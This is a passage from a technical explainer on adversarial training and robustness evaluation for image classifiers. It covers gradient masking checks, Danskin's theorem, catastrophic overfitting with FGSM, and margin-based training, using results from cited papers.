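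Because c is not infinitesimal, the estimate can smooth out narrow ripples and reflect a jump that the true gradient does not. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, but SPSA reduced it to about 10%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another adversarially trained network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks reached similar final losses for most images.

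Those results support PGD on these networks, but agreement with SPSA is weaker evidence than it looks. Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA and 70.6% under default PGD, a gap that would have raised suspicion. But one run of tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 39.0%. Anyone who compared SPSA with that run would have concluded that PGD was the stronger attack and the gradients were sound, even though the accuracy was still 34 points too high. SPSA also climbs from one point to the next, so many small peaks obstruct it too.

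Adversarial examples transferred from another network give an independent check, because they do not depend on the defended network's gradients. If they work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is failing. In the original paper on thermometer encoding, transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 80%. The opposite result is normal, and is little evidence that the direct attack is reliable. Kannan and colleagues, for example, reported 96.8% accuracy for logit squeezing under transferred examples and 86.4% under direct PGD. Transferred examples can also miss weaknesses, because they only test those that the two networks share. Uesato and colleagues describe an image-cleaning defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that had 75% accuracy under transferred examples but 0% under PGD on the whole system.

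A plot of the loss can reveal what obstructs PGD if it shows the right directions. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through an image along two random directions, and the surface of the clean-pairing network on MNIST had many local maxima. The surface for adversarial logit pairing also looked suspicious, with a local maximum at the original image, yet that network withstood their strongest attack. Tramèr and Boneh instead used the change that PGD had found as one direction and a change from a successful gradient-free attack as the other, and the loss on this plane looked like a staircase. A random plane would probably have missed the few pixels that mattered, but their method requires a successful attack first.

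Athalye and colleagues list two further warning signs: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, and random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. A failed random search rarely shows that no adversarial examples exist, because they can fill too small a share of the ball for even 100,000 random points to hit one.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat showing none of them as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. A network can show none of the signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masked gradients. A complete verifier avoids this problem if the network is small enough.

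## What imperfect maxima do to adversarial training

PGD's misses matter in training as well as in testing, because adversarial training adjusts the weights on whatever images the attack returns. If the attack stops at a poor maximum, the update lowers the loss there and may leave the worst case as it was, or make it worse. For each training image, the quantity to minimise is the worst-case loss as a function of the weights:

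$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

### Danskin's theorem

Gradient descent on φ looks awkward, because the worst-case image changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, lets us ignore that. It assumes that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

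$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where S\*(θ) contains the changes that reach the worst-case loss. If only one change reaches it, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of L at that change. For example, the maximum of θδ − δ²/2 over δ between −1 and 1 is θ²/2 when θ is in the same range, and it occurs at δ = θ. At θ = 0.6, the derivative of θ²/2 is 0.6, and so is the derivative of θδ with δ held at 0.6.

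Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify training on the worst-case image as if it were an ordinary one. They concluded that moving the weights against the gradient of the loss on that image lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that two of the theorem's assumptions fail, because ReLU units and max-pooling make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only local maxima.

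Kinks in the loss are a smaller problem than PGD's failure to find an exact maximiser. Training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites a version of Danskin's theorem that covers non-smooth losses. But that version still needs at least one exact maximiser, which PGD may not find. As an invented example, suppose the loss is max(0, θδ), with θ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1. The worst case is δ = 1, where the loss and the weight gradient are both 1. If PGD starts at δ = −0.5, the loss is flat in both δ and θ, so PGD doesn't move and the training step changes nothing.

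Mądry and colleagues note that each local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller set of changes. The update therefore lowers the worst case for an attacker confined to that smaller set, which is a much weaker guarantee. They also report that the loss on PGD's training images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But that loss would also fall if the network merely became harder for PGD to search, so the stronger evidence is that other attacks later did not do much better than PGD on the finished networks.

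### When two maxima tie

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the conclusion can fail even with an exact maximiser. The proof by Mądry and colleagues shows that the worst-case loss φ rises along g, the weight gradient at that maximiser. If φ were smooth, it would then fall along −g. But φ can have a kink where several maximisers tie, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as |t| does at 0. By Danskin's formula, φ rises along −g if any tied maximiser has a gradient more than 90° away from g.

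In an invented example with two weights, two changes to the same image, P and Q, both give a loss of 2. The weight gradient is (3, 1) at P and (−1, 1) at Q, and the loss at each is linear in the weights. If PGD finds P, a training step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). The loss at P falls to 1.0, but the loss at Q rises to 2.2. Training on Q would have raised the loss at P to 2.2 instead. A smaller learning rate η doesn't prevent this, since the worst-case loss still rises by 2η whichever change PGD finds.

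Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, that uses several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as finding the shortest weighted average of their gradients and stepping in the opposite direction. With a quarter of the weight on P and three quarters on Q, the average is (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 lowers both losses to 1.9.

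Ordinary training can recover from the bad step, however, if it always finds the current worst case:

| Training steps | Worst-case loss, training on the worst image | Worst-case loss, combined direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

After the first step Q is the worst case, so the next three steps train on Q and give the same result as the combined direction. The outcome is much worse if Q's basin of attraction is so small that PGD keeps finding P. A second step on P brings P's loss to 0 and Q's to 2.4. The network then appears perfectly robust when tested with PGD, but its worst-case loss is higher than at the start.

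Exact ties are presumably rare, but near ties cause the same trouble at ordinary learning rates. If Q starts at 1.95 instead of 2, a step on P with a learning rate of 0.1 still raises the worst case to 2.15, and only a learning rate below 0.025 lowers it. The narrow histograms of Mądry and colleagues show such near ties, with many separate maxima at almost the same loss. This similarity in loss makes PGD look reliable as an attack, but it also makes the simple form of Danskin's theorem less applicable. The histograms don't show whether the weight gradients at those maxima conflict.

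On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their direction increased robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's internal values). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The counterexample refutes the corollary, but these results give little reason to stop training such networks with PGD.

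Even exact maxima would not guarantee that adversarial training converges. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models training as a game in which the attacker and classifier alternate best responses. It proves that the game may never converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

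### Training on one-step attacks

FGSM gives a much poorer maximum than PGD at the usual budgets. Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images with ε = 8/255, and got these accuracies for the wider one:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 90.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own gradient | 95.1% |
| FGSM, made on a network from standard training | 53.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% |
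| PGD, made on another FGSM-trained copy | 0.0% |

The network did better on its own FGSM images than on unperturbed ones. This effect, known as label leaking, can happen because FGSM uses the true class to compute its perturbations, which are so limited in variety that a network can learn to recognise them. FGSM images from a different network lowered its accuracy far more, which is a sign of gradient masking. PGD images made on an independently trained copy fooled it every time, so the two had evidently learned similar weaknesses.

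*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains that training on one-step attacks can lead to gradient masking because masking lowers the loss on one-step adversarial images just as real robustness does. The risk is lower at smaller perturbation budgets because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD's result.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs a fraction of the computation that PGD training does, and it does not always fail. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started FGSM from a random point in the ball and trained CIFAR-10 networks that were about as robust as PGD-trained ones. Some runs, however, showed what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD climbed for many epochs (passes through the training set), then dropped to almost zero within a single epoch, while accuracy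 on the one-step training images stayed high.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a residual network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, classified 42.64% of test images correctly under 10-step PGD. The last checkpoint's accuracy was 1.49% under the same attack and 0.00% under Auto-PGD. Accuracy under FGSM barely changed, from 94.26% at the best checkpoint to 94.22% at the last, so anyone monitoring training with FGSM would have missed the collapse in PGD accuracy. Both FGSM accuracies are well above the accuracy on unperturbed images, so label leaking had probably begun before the collapse.

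Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity, the closeness of the loss to its straight-line estimate. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away in the ball. When a run collapsed, the two gradients stopped pointing in similar directions. Their method, GradAlign, discourages this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

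$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big).$$

The collapse can be sudden because it reinforces itself. Once the loss becomes slightly nonlinear, FGSM finds weaker adversarial images, and training on them does less to reduce the true worst-case loss, so the loss can become even more nonlinear. The measurements that Qin and colleagues made, described earlier, fit this account, since training with only one or two PGD steps left the loss far from linear and the network without robustness.

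Other remedies also try to keep the one-step image close to the worst case. Li (2024) notes that N-FGSM, which changes the random start, preserves local linearity about as well as GradAlign. Li also describes a method that checks several points along the FGSM direction. This makes sense because the full step may overshoot a damaging image on a curved loss surface.

More recently, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposed changing the shape of the step, without added noise or a penalty. It links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, however small its gradient. If only 10 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values mattered, moving just those by ε would shift the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.10, while the full FGSM step would shift it 1.74. Changing the other values would add nothing to the estimated gain in loss but would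 move the image far from where the attack measured the gradient. The method chooses a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for the step, based on how concentrated the gradient is.

### The loss surface over the weights

So far, "loss surface" has meant the loss as a function of the image. Training moves across a different surface, φ as a function of the weights, and good inner maxima can make that one harder to descend. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how it changes with the budget. For a loss with smooth gradients, they proved that

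$$\lVert\nabla\varphi(\theta_1)-\nabla\varphi(\theta_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where the two constants limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the image. The second term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. However small the training step, the worst-case image can jump from one maximum to another, and the gradient jumps with it. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

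Their one-weight illustration shows both the jump and its consequence. The loss is ln(1 + e^{θx}) and the original input is x = 1. For positive θ the attacker raises x as far as possible, and for negative θ lowers it. Working out the slopes of φ on either side of θ = 0 gives:

| Budget | Slope just below 0 | Slope just above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| ε = 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With the smaller budget, the loss keeps falling as θ becomes negative, so the model can learn something. With the larger one, the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough budget has the same effect on any linear classifier with three or more classes. Mądry and colleagues found a similar failure in small deep networks, which could end up predicting the same class for every image when trained on PGD images, although standard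 training worked on the same networks.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that with a large perturbation budget ε, the weight gradients were small early in training, so the network was slow to leave its initial state. Late in training, the gradients were larger than with a small budget and did not fade. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights also grew with ε. This is compatible with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that adversarial training lowers the curvature with respect to the pixels, because that curvature comes from a different Hessian.

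To test whether jumping maxima caused the curvature, Liu and colleagues shifted the network's weights slightly in opposite directions and ran PGD on both versions. The two versions had very similar perturbations when the shift was along a random direction, but much more different ones when it was along the most curved direction, as expected if jumping maxima cause the curvature.

They also raised the budget gradually during training instead of starting at its full value. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, a linear increase lowered the error under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss from 57.3% to 55.7%. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the error under Square Attack fell from 19.6% to 17.1%.

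All these measurements use PGD to approximate the worst case, which it does poorly on MNIST. The network trained with a constant budget had an error of 8.6% under the PGD attack used in training, less than half its error under Square Attack. The surface measured for this network is therefore that of PGD's loss, which may differ from that of φ. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack found fewer errors than PGD, so those measurements are easier to trust.

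### Maximising the margin during training

The choice of objective can also make the inner maximum a poor one. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender need different losses. Up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lowering this bound helps the defender limit the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing an error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin loss, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong, while the defender still minimises the cross-entropy.

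Their example works like points A and B in the section on stronger attacks, where an attacker who maximises the cross-entropy misses an error. Robey and colleagues stress that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but that requires an unlimited number of classes. With ten classes, the problem can only occur for images whose worst-case loss is at most ln 10.

Their attack, BETA, targets each wrong class separately, as MultiTargeted does, but they also use it for training. This table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their five test attacks found for each CIFAR-10 network:

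| Training attack | No attack, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 40.30% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, the 10-step BETA network was less than a point ahead of the PGD network, so cross-entropy maxima seem to have been almost as good for training. The difference was larger later in training, when the PGD network gradually lost robustness on test images, which is called robust overfitting, and the BETA networks hardly did. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. Their results support this, but stopping PGD training early recovers most of the difference. Ten BETA steps against nine wrong classes also take about nine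 times as many gradient computations as ten PGD steps. The theoretical guarantee requires the highest margin in the ball, and BETA, like PGD, only searches for it by following gradients.

### How accurate the maxima must be

Training seems to tolerate fairly large errors in the maxima, provided that the errors don't follow a pattern the network can exploit. When Qin and colleagues trained with 16 PGD steps instead of four, accuracy under a strong attack rose by only 0.23 points. Mądry and colleagues used a single PGD start per image in training, reasoning that each image gets a new random start in every epoch. PGD may find a maximum in one epoch that it missed in the previous one, although the weights have changed by then.

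Even the perturbation strength may not need to be the same for every training image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that varying it for images near decision boundaries had little effect on robustness. Liu and colleagues remark that nobody fully understands why networks trained on suboptimal adversarial examples can resist stronger ones.

Missing an adversarial example matters more in a robustness test than in training, because training can correct the miss in a later epoch, while every miss in a test raises the reported accuracy. The 40-step PGD attack with one start was good enough to train the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, but when used as a test it missed many adversarial examples of the kind that later attacks found. A network trained with a weak attack can still be robust, but only a stronger attack or a verifier can show whether it is.
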